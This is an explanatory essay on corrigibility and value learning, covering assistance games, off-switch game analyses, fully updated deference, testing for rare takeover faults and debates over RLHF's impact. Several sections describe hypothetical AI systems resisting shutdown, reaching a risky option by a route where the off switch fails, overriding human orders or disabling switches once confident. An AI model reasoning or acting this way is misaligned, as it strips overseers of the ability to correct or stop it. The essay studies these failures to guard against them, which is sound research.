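If an auditor can't rule out that a system has the wrong goal, people need to be able to stop it. Russell proposes keeping the system unsure of what people want, so that it has a reason to let them correct it.

### A game with one secret

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this proposal into a game, which researchers now usually call an *assistance game*. It extends the Markov decision process to two players:

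- At each step the human takes an action $a^H$ and the robot takes an action $a^R$. The next state depends on both.
- The reward $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$ depends on parameters $\theta$ that describe what the human wants. Only she knows $\theta$.
- Both players know the probability of each possible $\theta$ at the start.
- Both players receive the same reward.

A robot that adopted a human's inferred goals as its own might try to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot is rewarded only if the human gets her coffee, so it has reason to learn what she wants and she has reason to teach it.

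In the paper's example, a woman makes two office supplies, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.54 to her and a staple 0.46. If she ignored the robot, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.08. The robot would infer that she prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 48.6. If she makes one of each instead, her two items are worth only 1, but a robot that recognizes this as a signal to make both makes 50 of each, worth 50. Ordinary IRL assumes that she acts as if the robot weren't there, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this is generally not her best strategy.

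### What the robot gains by waiting

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the idea to shutdown. A robot has a plan worth $U$ to a woman, and $U$ may be negative. She knows $U$ but the robot doesn't. The robot can carry out the plan without letting her stop it, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the plan and wait for her decision.

If she is rational, she allows the plan when $U$ is positive and switches the robot off when it is negative. Waiting is therefore worth the expected value of $\max(U,0)$. Without her, the robot can only compare the plan's average value with 0. Its gain from waiting is

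$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}\big(\max(U,0)\big)-\max\big(\mathbb{E}(U),0\big)$$

This is never negative, because she chooses after seeing $U$ and the robot would have to choose before. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

Suppose the plan is worth either 10 or −40. Here are two robots with different beliefs about it:

| Probability of 10 | Probability of −40 | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Gain from waiting |
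|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 9.95 | 9.99 | 0.04 |

If asking reduces the payoff by 0.05, perhaps because the woman is busy, the first robot asks and the second goes ahead. If the first robot's probabilities are right, the second loses an average of 7.95 by not asking. The formula is correct for both robots, but the second one's false confidence removes its reason to wait. A learner that has become certain of the wrong goal, like the one watching the walker at the junction, also has no reason to wait.

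The second robot also tolerates much less human error. Suppose the woman chooses wrongly a fraction $e$ of the time. Ignoring any loss from asking her, the gain from waiting is $8-16e$ for the first robot and $0.04-10.03e$ for the second. The first should therefore defer to anyone who is right more than half the time, while the second should override anyone who is wrong more than about once in 250 times.

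Overriding people is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, they show that

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\big(\pi'(U)\big)-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human allows a plan worth $U$, $\pi'$ is its slope, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the human's choices depend strongly on $U$. The second is what the robot would lose if she pressed the switch at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends this to any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

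Making the robot as unsure as possible doesn't solve the problem, because it would then fail to find plans worth proposing. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Adding uncertainty beyond that point made it more willing to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell further when it had more actions to choose from.

The game also lasts only one round. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* considers a game of 100 rounds in which the human responds to the robot's first proposal by telling it to switch off. The robot learns that this plan is bad but that another might be good, so it does nothing for a round and then proposes the other plan. Giving the human a third answer, "wait", solves this, because "off" then means that no other plan is worth trying. Even so, a household robot that asked permission before touching every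 mug would be useless, so the best robot sometimes acts without asking. The post points out that such failures are fairly mild, since the robot usually pauses and rarely carries out a plan that someone has just rejected.

### A plus sign for a minus sign

These results assume that the robot interprets people correctly. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a programmer's mistake can remove the robot's incentive to follow shutdown commands.

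A system chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth $2-52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The risky option is worth 2 or −50. In 10% of systems, someone has typed a plus sign instead of the minus sign, so the system computes 2 or 54. Such a system takes the risky option whatever the human recommends, because it looks better for either value of $\theta$. In 5% of cases, the system is faulty and $\theta=1$, which lowers the average result by 2.5. The other 95% of cases can add at most 1.9, so people would do better not to use the system.

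Adding an off switch doesn't help, because an order to shut down gives the faulty system information about $\theta$, but no value of $\theta$ would lead it to shut down.

Carey then considers a system whose code forces it to obey a shutdown order. The human recommends the safe option. A working system takes it and earns 1, while a faulty one heads for the risky option, is shut down by the human and earns 0, so the average is 0.9. But if the faulty system can reach the risky option by a route where the switch doesn't work, it will do so. A large reward for shutting down would remove this incentive, but it would also make working systems shut down. Compensating the system for exactly what it expects to lose by shutting down works if avoiding the switch leaves it slightly worse off, and fails if it gains something by avoiding the switch, such as parts it can reuse.

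Carey argues that an off switch shouldn't depend on an error-free prior and reward function, because it exists for cases in which everything else has gone wrong. This responds to the possible objection that any safety method fails if someone programs it wrongly. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in a system with no incentive to remove it. Carey thinks this is feasible within the framework but doesn't construct such a system.

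### Orders that no preference explains

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a more common error, in which the robot doesn't account for some things people care about. In their model, a person gives orders and the robot decides whether to follow them.

If a robot's model is correct and the person giving orders sometimes makes mistakes, the robot serves her better by acting on the preferences it infers than by following every order. It becomes less obedient as it learns, and eventually follows only the orders that are best for her.

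When Milli and colleagues removed some of the features from the robot's model, the robot disobeyed more often than it should have, and it could do worse than a robot that simply followed orders. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient than it needed to be, but it still did better than the fully obedient one. Designers who are unsure which features matter should therefore include too many rather than too few.

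Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. Suppose a robot knows the prices of shirts but not their colours, and a woman orders a mid-priced shirt because it is green. The robot can represent only a preference for higher prices or for lower ones. With either preference, she would have ordered the most expensive shirt or the cheapest, so nothing the robot can represent explains her order.

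The robot obeys the first ten orders and tests each one separately. It infers preferences from that order alone, then checks whether the order would be the best choice under those preferences. If too many orders fail the test, the robot keeps obeying. In simulations with missing features, this robot did better than one without the test, and it did equally well when no features were missing. The robot arm that learned little from unexplained pushes used a similar idea.

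Carey describes a fault that a test of this kind would miss. Suppose the robot treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. It watches a person choose the good one every time and predicts her choices perfectly, so it passes. When the robot starts acting by itself, it always performs the bad one. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will ignore every later order to shut down.

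### When there is nothing left to learn

Yudkowsky's objection, the *problem of fully updated deference*, applies even without a programming error. In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about $U$ only by letting the human decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then choose for itself.

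Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection with a machine that thinks people want either red paperclips or yellow staples. Suppose it gives each theory a probability of one half, and values making the right product at 100 and the wrong one at zero. If it shut down, people would pursue their own goals, which it values at 60 under either theory. Guessing has an expected value of 50, so shutting down is better than guessing. But if the machine stays on and finds out which theory is true, it can get nearly 100. It therefore resists shutdown, asks questions until it settles on a product, and then fills the world with more of that product than anyone wanted.

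A machine that can foresee this also has a reason to resist before it has learned anything. It is uncertain only about which goal in its prior is right, and it cannot learn a goal outside that prior.

Russell replied that the machine would let people switch it off, for the reasons given in the original paper. He said it would start from a weak prior and converge only gradually. He also argued that giving a machine a method for finding human values is real progress, just as having an algorithm for square roots is better than guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed that learning values is easier than writing them down, but maintained that a method that learns the wrong values does nothing to make the machine accept shutdown.

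The disagreement depends largely on misspecification, as a commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* pointed out. Human irrationality does little harm if the machine has an exact model of it and a prior that includes people's true values. Such a machine might eventually stop deferring, but by then it would have learned what people want. If the model of people or the prior is wrong, more evidence can make the machine certain of a wrong goal, so that it stops deferring just when people most need to correct it. In the off-switch result, uncertainty therefore gives people time to find the error, but doesn't ensure they find it before the machine stops deferring.

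### What the assistant can see

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that when an assistant and a human know different things, the assistant can have a reason to bypass the off switch even if it has the right goal and the human is perfectly rational.

A user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and these are the payoffs from running the code:

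| User's system | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should refuse on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The average result is 1. If the assistant instead runs code for 1.0 without asking and asks only about code for 2.0, the average rises to 1.75, and no other arrangement does as well.

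An assistant can always defer to someone who knows everything it knows. When the person knows only some of it, giving her more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three system versions, the assistant always asks the user when she knows only the first digit of her version number, but asks only half the time when she knows the whole number. Letting the assistant send messages can also reduce how often it defers. Garber and colleagues construct games in which an assistant that always asks will almost never ask once it has one more possible message. If it can tell the user everything it sees, it can always defer.

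The user benefits when the assistant acts without asking, so it isn't obvious that this is a problem. Garber and colleagues argue that a model's payoffs may not include everything people care about, so an assistant that avoids shutdown to maximise them could do harm. They leave open how often this happens in practice.

A different approach is to require deference directly. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives a system five separate objectives in strict order of priority: deference, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and, last, the task. Nayebi proves that such a system is corrigible in Garber and colleagues' game. Its deference does not depend on uncertainty about the task, but someone has to specify the higher-priority objectives correctly.

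### Would a nearly right learner fix itself?

A more hopeful argument is that a machine with nearly the right goal would correct its remaining errors. Paul Christiano, the lead author of the work on learning from comparisons of clips, describes corrigibility as a broad basin of attraction. A machine that is corrigible enough tends to become more so, because in trying to do what people want, it would also try to find out where it has misunderstood them.

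Dearnaley's *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* extends this to any sufficiently capable system that starts close enough to full alignment. Such a system could work out that it ought to learn people's values, or adopt the idea from the research literature. It must also be willing to change its utility function, or whatever else it uses to rank outcomes.

This puts a condition on the kind of initial error as well as its size. Suppose an assistant believes that Bob values smoking, and each of the 10,000 cigarettes it has seen him smoke has multiplied the odds of that theory by 1.01. The odds are now about $10^{43}$ to 1. Bob then says he wishes he could stop. If the assistant treats this as one more piece of evidence and divides the odds by 1,000, it remains almost certain that he values smoking. To correct itself, it would have to take Bob's remark as a sign that it has been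 misinterpreting his smoking.

The machine therefore stays correctable only if the initial error leaves it able to recognise a correction and willing to act on it. A robot with absurd beliefs about towels could meet this condition, but a single-character error makes Carey's system fail it. The condition also depends on the machine's goals, since a system could understand people's values perfectly and not care about them.

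In the discussion of *Alignment has a Basin of Attraction*, a critic questioned the claim that developers would have to make a really bad mistake to miss the basin, and suggested that such mistakes might be normal on a first attempt. Dearnaley replied that working on these ideas had made alignment seem a good deal easier. Neither had a measurement of the basin's width.

### Building a house without the blueprint

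Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in toy settings, usually with about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced an assistance game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A person builds a house in a version of Minecraft, a game in which players place and break blocks, while an assistant helps without seeing the plan. Both gain 1 point for each correct change and lose 1 point for each wrong one.

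An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method learned to do almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, which helped slightly. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building.

AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from choosing what to do. A neural network predicts which type of block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. The program then searches through possible sequences of actions, much as AlphaZero does in chess, and scores them using these predictions.

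Training also required a simulated person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people and compared eight models of how the people played. A model that approximated Boltzmann rationality predicted their actions very badly, with an average error of 12.2 on a logarithmic scale. A model that combined imitation with planning had an error of about 2.0 and built at roughly human speed, so they used it as the simulated person.

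| Assistant | Actions the simulated person needed | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Trained to imitate a human expert assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with its help than when they built alone. After someone broke one or two wrong blocks, the assistant often broke the others.

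This is good evidence that a machine unsure of its goal can learn from corrections in a fairly complex task. It is much weaker evidence about shutdown, because the assistant had no off switch to protect or disable. The training and test houses also came from the same collection, so the assistant was tested only on the kinds of goals it had been trained on. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way, with another model playing a user whose task the assistant has to work out.

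*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that a robot watching a perfectly rational person act can remain unsure of her goal. Suppose someone who wants soup must go to the kitchen, while someone who wants to read can go equally well to the kitchen or the study. If both goals were equally likely at first, seeing her enter the kitchen raises the probability of soup only to two thirds. If she knew the robot was watching and always chose the study when she wanted to read, entering the kitchen would show that she wanted soup. The paper analyses a solution of this kind, in which the person acts partly to teach the robot and the robot takes that into account.

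### Staying on familiar ground

A machine can also limit the harm from a wrong goal by avoiding situations unlike those it learned from. The robot that used inverse reward design did this when it went around lava that its designer hadn't considered. One way to get this behaviour is to judge each plan by the worst of the rewards that still seem possible, instead of by their average.

A worst-case planner is less sensitive to false confidence. For the plan worth 10 or −40, it gives the possible loss of 40 the same weight whether the probability is 0.2 or 0.001, so it won't act without permission in either case. But it is also far too cautious. If asking reduces the payoff by 0.05, the planner switches itself off without asking, because asking might leave it 0.05 worse off.

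A more useful version would ignore very improbable rewards, but an overconfident learner might then ignore the true one. The machine also has to detect when a situation is unfamiliar. If a robot has learned only from cotton towels and can't tell silk from cotton, it will handle silk with no extra care.

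## Ways in which more research on value learning could help or harm

More research on value learning could help by giving machines better models of people, which would make the machines easier to correct. But better value learning also makes machines more useful, and companies may then sell them before anyone knows how often they go badly wrong.

### More people looking for mistakes

Researchers in this field find each other's errors, and their own, though sometimes slowly. Skalse and Abate took about a year to disprove their guess about nearly correct discount factors. Carey found a weakness in the off-switch game the year after it appeared, but Garber and colleagues' paper on assistants and users who know different things came eight years after the game. With more people looking, some of these discoveries might have come sooner.

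Joar Skalse argues for more researchers in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*. The goal is a theory that would let researchers determine, for any reward learning method, whether it ends up with a good reward, how much data it needs, and which assumptions about people it depends on. The theory should also explain how to safely optimise a reward known to be within some distance of the true one. Skalse reports that these questions have proved "very tractable" although few people work on them, and thinks that with a little more attention, a mathematical theory of how to specify goals could take one to three years. He made that estimate without assuming help from strong AI proof assistants, which have since arrived.

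People tend to be optimistic about their own field, but many of the theorems so far prove that something can't be guaranteed. Such results are still useful. Skalse wanted to know whether a small error in the behavioural model leads to a proportionally small error in the inferred reward. If it does, IRL could be very powerful, because there is far more ordinary human behaviour to learn from than human judgements of AI outputs. If it doesn't, "we should probably give up on IRL". Skalse and Abate's 2024 theorem suggests the second answer, at least for a learner that considers every possible reward. A theorem like that has little commercial use, so it should do little to speed up risky products.

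Skalse expects learned rewards to become more important as AI systems go beyond what people can do. A chess program can imitate strong players, but it needs something to maximise before it can outclass them with new strategies. The agenda doesn't cover whether a trained system adopts the goal it is given, which Skalse says may be the bigger problem.

Research could also help by finding good reward functions before developers start improvising their own. *My AGI Threat Model* predicts that AI developers will sooner or later ask which reward function would keep a system under control, and that many will proceed by trial and error unless safety researchers have an answer ready. Some will reward a system for text that a person approves of, and others will try rewards that aren't even superficially safe, such as one that goes up with their bank balance. The prediction of trial and error is plausible,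 because eight teams of self-driving researchers tuned their rewards that way.

Useful methods might also draw in mainstream researchers, as Krueger suggested. Some institutions now recruit them directly. For example, *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* comes from a talk that Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gave in October 2025 at a conference for experts from other relevant fields.

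### A year without an accident

*Risks from Approximate Value Learning* describes a robot that has learned to fold towels from a good but imperfect value-learning algorithm. In every second of operation, it has a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding to take over the world. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the chance that the robot gets through a year of safety tests is

$$\left(1-10^{-8}\right)^{31{,}500{,}000}\approx e^{-0.315}\approx 0.73$$

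On average the robot fails after 100 million seconds, or about 3.2 years. The risk is the same every second, so passing the tests doesn't make later failure less likely. A robot that has behaved well for a year will still fail after another 3.2 years on average.

A careful company would test more than one robot. If it ran a thousand at once, the first failure would occur after about 28 hours on average. Even with ten robots, there would be a 96% chance of at least one failure within a year. A company would therefore miss a random fault this frequent only if it did very little testing.

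Because all the robots run the same software, testing a thousand of them in a test hall may reveal no more than testing one if the software misbehaves only when the misbehavior is likely to succeed. The robots could all fold towels perfectly for a year and then fail in the same week, once they were in people's homes.

Even random faults become impossible to test for if they are rare enough. Suppose a company plans to sell a million robots and wants at most a 1% chance that any of them tries to take over the world in ten years. The fault would have to be about 300 million times rarer than in Krueger's example. To confirm this with 95% confidence by testing alone, the company would need about 3 billion robot-years without a failure. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Russell similarly thinks companies must make AI systems "millions of times safer" to match the risk that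 people accept from sources such as nuclear reactors. The difficulty of testing for such rare faults is a strong argument for Skalse's kind of research, which aims at guarantees that follow from stated assumptions, because people can check those assumptions without billions of robot-years of testing.

### What the robot replaces

Without good enough value learning, towel-folding might remain a job for people, or engineers might build a towel-folding robot from several separately trained parts joined by hand-written rules. That robot would work less well but be safer. Krueger worries that value learning makes the riskier design the better product. In that case, the robot built with value learning adds to the total risk even if its algorithm is the safest of its kind.

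This argument applies only where the older method was safer. In driving, a learned reward might replace one of the hand-written rewards that scored a crash above staying parked, and that could well be an improvement.

Krueger (2023) generalizes the argument in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, calling it the "ditch of danger". Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, because it doesn't do what they want. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful while it is still untrustworthy, and the incentive to deploy it becomes huge. Krueger imagines someone who could make a billion dollars from a system that has a one in a million chance of killing everybody.

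Suppose a life is worth $10 million. A one-in-a-million risk of death then costs the developer $10 in expectation, against a gain of $1 billion. The expected cost to all 8 billion people is $80 billion. A fully informed developer who cares only about money and their own survival would still go ahead.

Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call this the "dangerous valley problem" and count it among four ways in which work on alignment can backfire. It is possible to make the valley visible with a few invented numbers:

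| Amount of safety research | Chance that a company deploys the system | Chance of catastrophe if it does | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Some | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| A great deal | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |

Every increase in research makes the system itself safer, yet the overall risk triples before it falls.

How much harm partial progress on value learning does depends on how hard the full problem is. Nobody would buy a cleaning robot that occasionally kills a baby. If researchers fix that fault, the company can sell the robot and use the profits to build a more powerful one, which may have entirely different faults. If those later faults are very hard to fix, the early research will have mainly increased sales, with little benefit to safety. If they are only moderately hard to fix, the same research might make the difference between a safe system and an unsafe one.

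The effect of funding research also depends on whether someone else would have done it anyway. A company will pay to stop its chatbot from insulting customers. If a charity pays for that research, the company can spend the money it saves on making the chatbot more capable. It is harder for any one company to profit from abstract theory that would help every developer a little, so a charity that funds such theory is more likely to support work that would not otherwise be done. Guest and colleagues advise governments and foundations to favour work that reduces large-scale risks by a lot relative to how much more useful it makes AI systems, partly because companies are likely to neglect it.

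*AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that most research that helps people point an AI system at a goal probably also helps them build more capable systems. This seems especially true of value learning. A machine that could tell whether a smoker values smoking would need to understand human psychology well, and it could use that understanding to sell the smoker cigarettes.

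Learning a user's wishes more accurately can also be dangerous if the user means harm. Guest and colleagues describe an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained with human feedback to be as helpful as possible, but had not yet trained to be harmless. Nobody suggests that OpenAI meant to release this version. When a tester played a radical who wanted to slow down AI, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them, with reasons for each.

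### Just short of the target

Yudkowsky's argument that value is fragile is mainly about futures that contain almost nothing of worth. On the website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik considers a worse future, one full of suffering *because* a machine's values are close to ours.

If people ask a machine to fill the universe with happy creatures, and it has learned a slightly wrong definition of happiness, it might create enormous numbers of minds with severe depression or anxiety. Tomasik calls outcomes like this "near misses". A machine designed only to make paperclips, by contrast, would not have creating minds as a goal.

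In the extreme case, a machine learns human values perfectly but pursues their opposite because of a flipped sign. It would make the universe as bad as possible, and a more accurate account of our values would make it better at doing so. Tomasik regards the flipped sign as a toy example that is hopefully unrealistic, and notes that independent teams could check each other's work.

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a small case in which a model was accidentally trained to do the opposite of what people wanted. The researchers were training a language model with 774 million parameters to continue passages of text in ways that people liked. When someone reorganised the code, a bug reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty for moving away from the original model, and the text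 stayed fluent. The researchers had told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. They were asleep and found out only when training had finished.

The instruction about explicit text was meant to make the model better behaved, but once the sign was wrong, it led the model to produce explicit text. The harm was trivial because this was an experiment, and a bug with such obvious effects is easy to fix afterwards. If the system could resist correction, its makers would not be able to fix the bug afterwards.

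Tomasik compares the risk of near misses to the Laffer curve in economics, which shows tax revenue rising and then falling as the tax rate goes up. A near miss can't happen with no alignment research, because nobody tries to give a machine human values, or with perfect research, because the machine gets those values right. The risk peaks somewhere in between, but nobody knows where. More research increases the risk if we haven't yet reached the peak.

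For someone who cares only about reducing suffering, the possible loss is much larger than the possible gain. Suppose that by default the future would contain a millionth of the suffering that it could contain. A machine that opposes suffering can at best remove that millionth, while one with the sign reversed would create all the rest. If a reversal has more than a one in a million chance, then on this simple calculation it would be better not to give the machine the goal at all. The calculation comes out differently for someone who wants more happiness. If the future would contain very little happiness anyway, a reversed sign can't take much away, and a correct one could add an enormous amount. (This ignores any suffering that the reversed machine might cause.)

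Tomasik doesn't conclude that alignment research is harmful, because the curve shows only the suffering that comes from near misses, and a paperclip machine could also cause a lot. It might run simulations of people or animals in agony if they helped it make paperclips, while a machine with nearly human values might at least avoid creating the worst kinds of pain. A nearly aligned machine might also have a mistaken concept of sentience and create fewer minds that can suffer. Tomasik has no firm opinion on whether a near miss or a paperclip machine would be worse overall, and suggests that people worried about near misses study how to avoid them instead of trying to change the total amount of alignment research. That seems right, because checking for sign errors is useful wherever we are on the curve.

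### One out of ten

In 2020, the AI researcher Critch rated ten research areas by how much new contributions to each would help prevent human extinction. Preference learning, which includes most of value learning, tied for last. Critch calls the scores entirely subjective.

| Research area | Helpfulness (out of 10) | Neglect in 2020 (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (making a system's reasoning understandable) | 8 | 6 |
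| Accountability | 8 | 7 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 5 |
| Fairness | 6 | 3 |
| Human–robot interaction | 6 | 4 |
| Side-effect minimisation | 4 | 5 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of agents and decisions) | 3 | 8 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 4 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 1 |
| Robustness in unfamiliar situations | 1 | 3 |

Critch expects companies to use preference learning mostly to model consumers just well enough to sell them products and get them to click on ads. The advertising industry has always needed such models, so the area doesn't lack money or people. Progress in preference learning also brings powerful systems into use sooner, which leaves less time to negotiate treaties about them. Most of this research concerns one person and one machine, while Critch thinks the hardest dangers will come from many people and many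 machines interacting.

Interpretability and social choice score well because they could help society govern AI. Companies can dismiss a public demand as impossible if nobody knows how to build a system that meets it, but doing so is harder once researchers have published a method.

Preference learning might deserve more credit by this standard. Laws tend to require things like fairness or honesty, which nobody can write down as a formula. Developers could comply by collecting people's judgements of which behaviour counts as fair, training a system on them, and making sure it behaves the same way in new situations. That would combine the two areas at the bottom of Critch's table.

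The table also gives little weight to the most direct reason for value learning, which is that a very capable machine might otherwise pursue something nobody wants. Developers who could control what their systems aim for would presumably avoid this. Critch's worry about speed also depends on how companies decide when to release a product. If they wait for a fixed level of reliability, better research only brings the release date forward, but if they weigh reliability against cost and speed, some of the improvement goes into making the product safer.

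### When the benefits win

These arguments differ partly over whether error rates fall faster than deployment grows. A thousand of Krueger's robots would fail about 315 times a year. If research makes the fault ten times rarer and the company sells 5,000 of the improved robots, they would fail about 158 times a year. If it sells 100,000, they would fail about 3,150 times. Critch makes a related calculation for a million uses of AI, any one of which could end in disaster. For us to be just 55% sure that all of them are safe, each would need, on average, a 99.99994% chance of being safe.

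Counting failures makes sense only if people survive the first one. If a robot spills coffee, the company can recall it and fix the fault, so deploying a slightly faulty robot quickly may even teach people something. After a successful takeover, people would have no chance to fix the fault and try again.

Research that makes visible faults rarer helps if it also makes hidden faults rarer. If it removes only the visible ones, the robot looks safer than it is and people lose the warning those faults gave them. Guest and colleagues call this a false sense of security and recommend outside auditors, who should bear in mind that serious faults can be hard to detect. Nobody knows how common hidden faults will be. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* describes two possible worlds, one in which alignment is a security problem with the AI as an adversary, and one in which it is a search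 for training methods that lead to good behaviour. We don't know which world we are in. If alignment is a security problem, a year of good behaviour is very weak evidence that the AI is safe.

Even a clear warning helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI suggested that a device like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets a worker halt the production line, could have prevented the GPT-2 accident by allowing anyone who rated the text to stop the training. This is an easy fix for a team that wants to stop, but it would not restrain a developer who stands to gain a billion dollars and has already taken the risk into account.

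For that developer, Guest and colleagues recommend licences that would let a regulator block a deployment, and ways to change or withdraw a system if evidence of a serious fault emerges later. With these measures in place, they are confident that public support for alignment research would be very beneficial. Transformer reports that Russell also thinks safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation.

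A research programme can be hard to stop, because the people who earn their living from it have reasons to keep it going and are often the only ones who know enough to judge it. This weakens the argument that, if the considerations above don't settle whether a line of research is worth doing, it should continue because a programme is easier to stop than to start.

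## What the spread of learning from human feedback shows about research attention

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the only value learning method to have received very wide attention, so its history provides a real example for judging whether such attention helps. Safety researchers developed it, and companies then used it to build their chatbots. People who followed the work closely still disagree about whether this made the world safer.

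### From a backflip to a product

*Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023) describes learning from human feedback as the first step of a longer plan. The simplest way Christiano could see to align an AI system was to have people judge its actions by their likely consequences, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and train it to earn good judgements. He expected simple versions to have problems, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to stop it. He wanted to work on remedies such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a person decides who is right. But most researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so he set out to show that it worked.

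The simulated backflip showed this for robots in 2017, but language took longer. An early language prototype that year wasn't promising enough to expand. In 2019, a larger OpenAI team finished its first project on language models, in which GPT-2 learned to write explicit text because of a reversed sign. Christiano's team then improved the method until it seemed ready for commercial use, and some of its members began applying it to products.

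*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports how well this worked for InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, people preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of the task. (InstructGPT had also trained on answers written by people, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the reward model.)

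This was progress on alignment in the sense that the models did more of what users asked. It was also commercially valuable because a model with less than a hundredth of the parameters costs far less to run. Krueger's worry about deployment starts from this kind of improvement.

### Christiano's defence

Christiano mainly argues that researchers can't do much about the harder problems until someone has built the basic solution. Few people will work on the failures of a method that nobody has tried, and many of the more ambitious proposals, including debate, also need a reward learned from an expensive judge. Later research supports him on the first point. Much of what we know about overoptimisation in language models comes from systems trained on human preferences, such as the reward models that all overrated lists.

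He also thinks developing RLHF did little harm. He argues that imitating good answers works nearly as well, so companies could have built decent products without RLHF, and that somebody would have developed it once it mattered commercially. In his view, holding it back would have led people to underestimate language models, so investment would have grown more slowly at first and then more abruptly when they noticed their mistake. His "wild guess" is that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent, which brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

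The argument against his impact that he finds most compelling is that most of the methods meant to follow RLHF didn't work well on GPT-3 and seem to have started working only with later models. He had expected debate to give interesting results with much smaller models, and was wrong by a factor of about 100. Safety researchers could therefore have left RLHF to the companies and spent those years on something else. This weakens his main argument a good deal, because developing RLHF early is less useful if the methods meant to follow it don't work yet.

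### Days or months

In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a critic was baffled that anyone could call RLHF commercially unimportant just after ChatGPT's success. The critic guessed that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft, and gave RLHF most of the credit. When UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users within two months, the critic raised their own estimate of its impact by half.

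Christiano and the critic disagreed less than it seemed. The critic estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, which would make $10 billion 2–5% of the total, and Christiano had little trouble accepting that. They disagreed more about what the money would do and why ChatGPT had succeeded.

| | Christiano | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| How much sooner human-level AI arrives because of ChatGPT's release | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
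| Main reasons for ChatGPT's success | A free, convenient chat interface and a better underlying model | RLHF, for at least half of the effect |
| ChatGPT without RLHF | About as successful, if trained on good dialogues | Much harder to keep from saying controversial things |

If RLHF deserves half the credit, the critic's estimate implies that it brought human-level AI forward by 4–8 weeks. All these numbers are guesses, and they leave out the critic's main worry, that more companies had entered the race and would make regulation harder.

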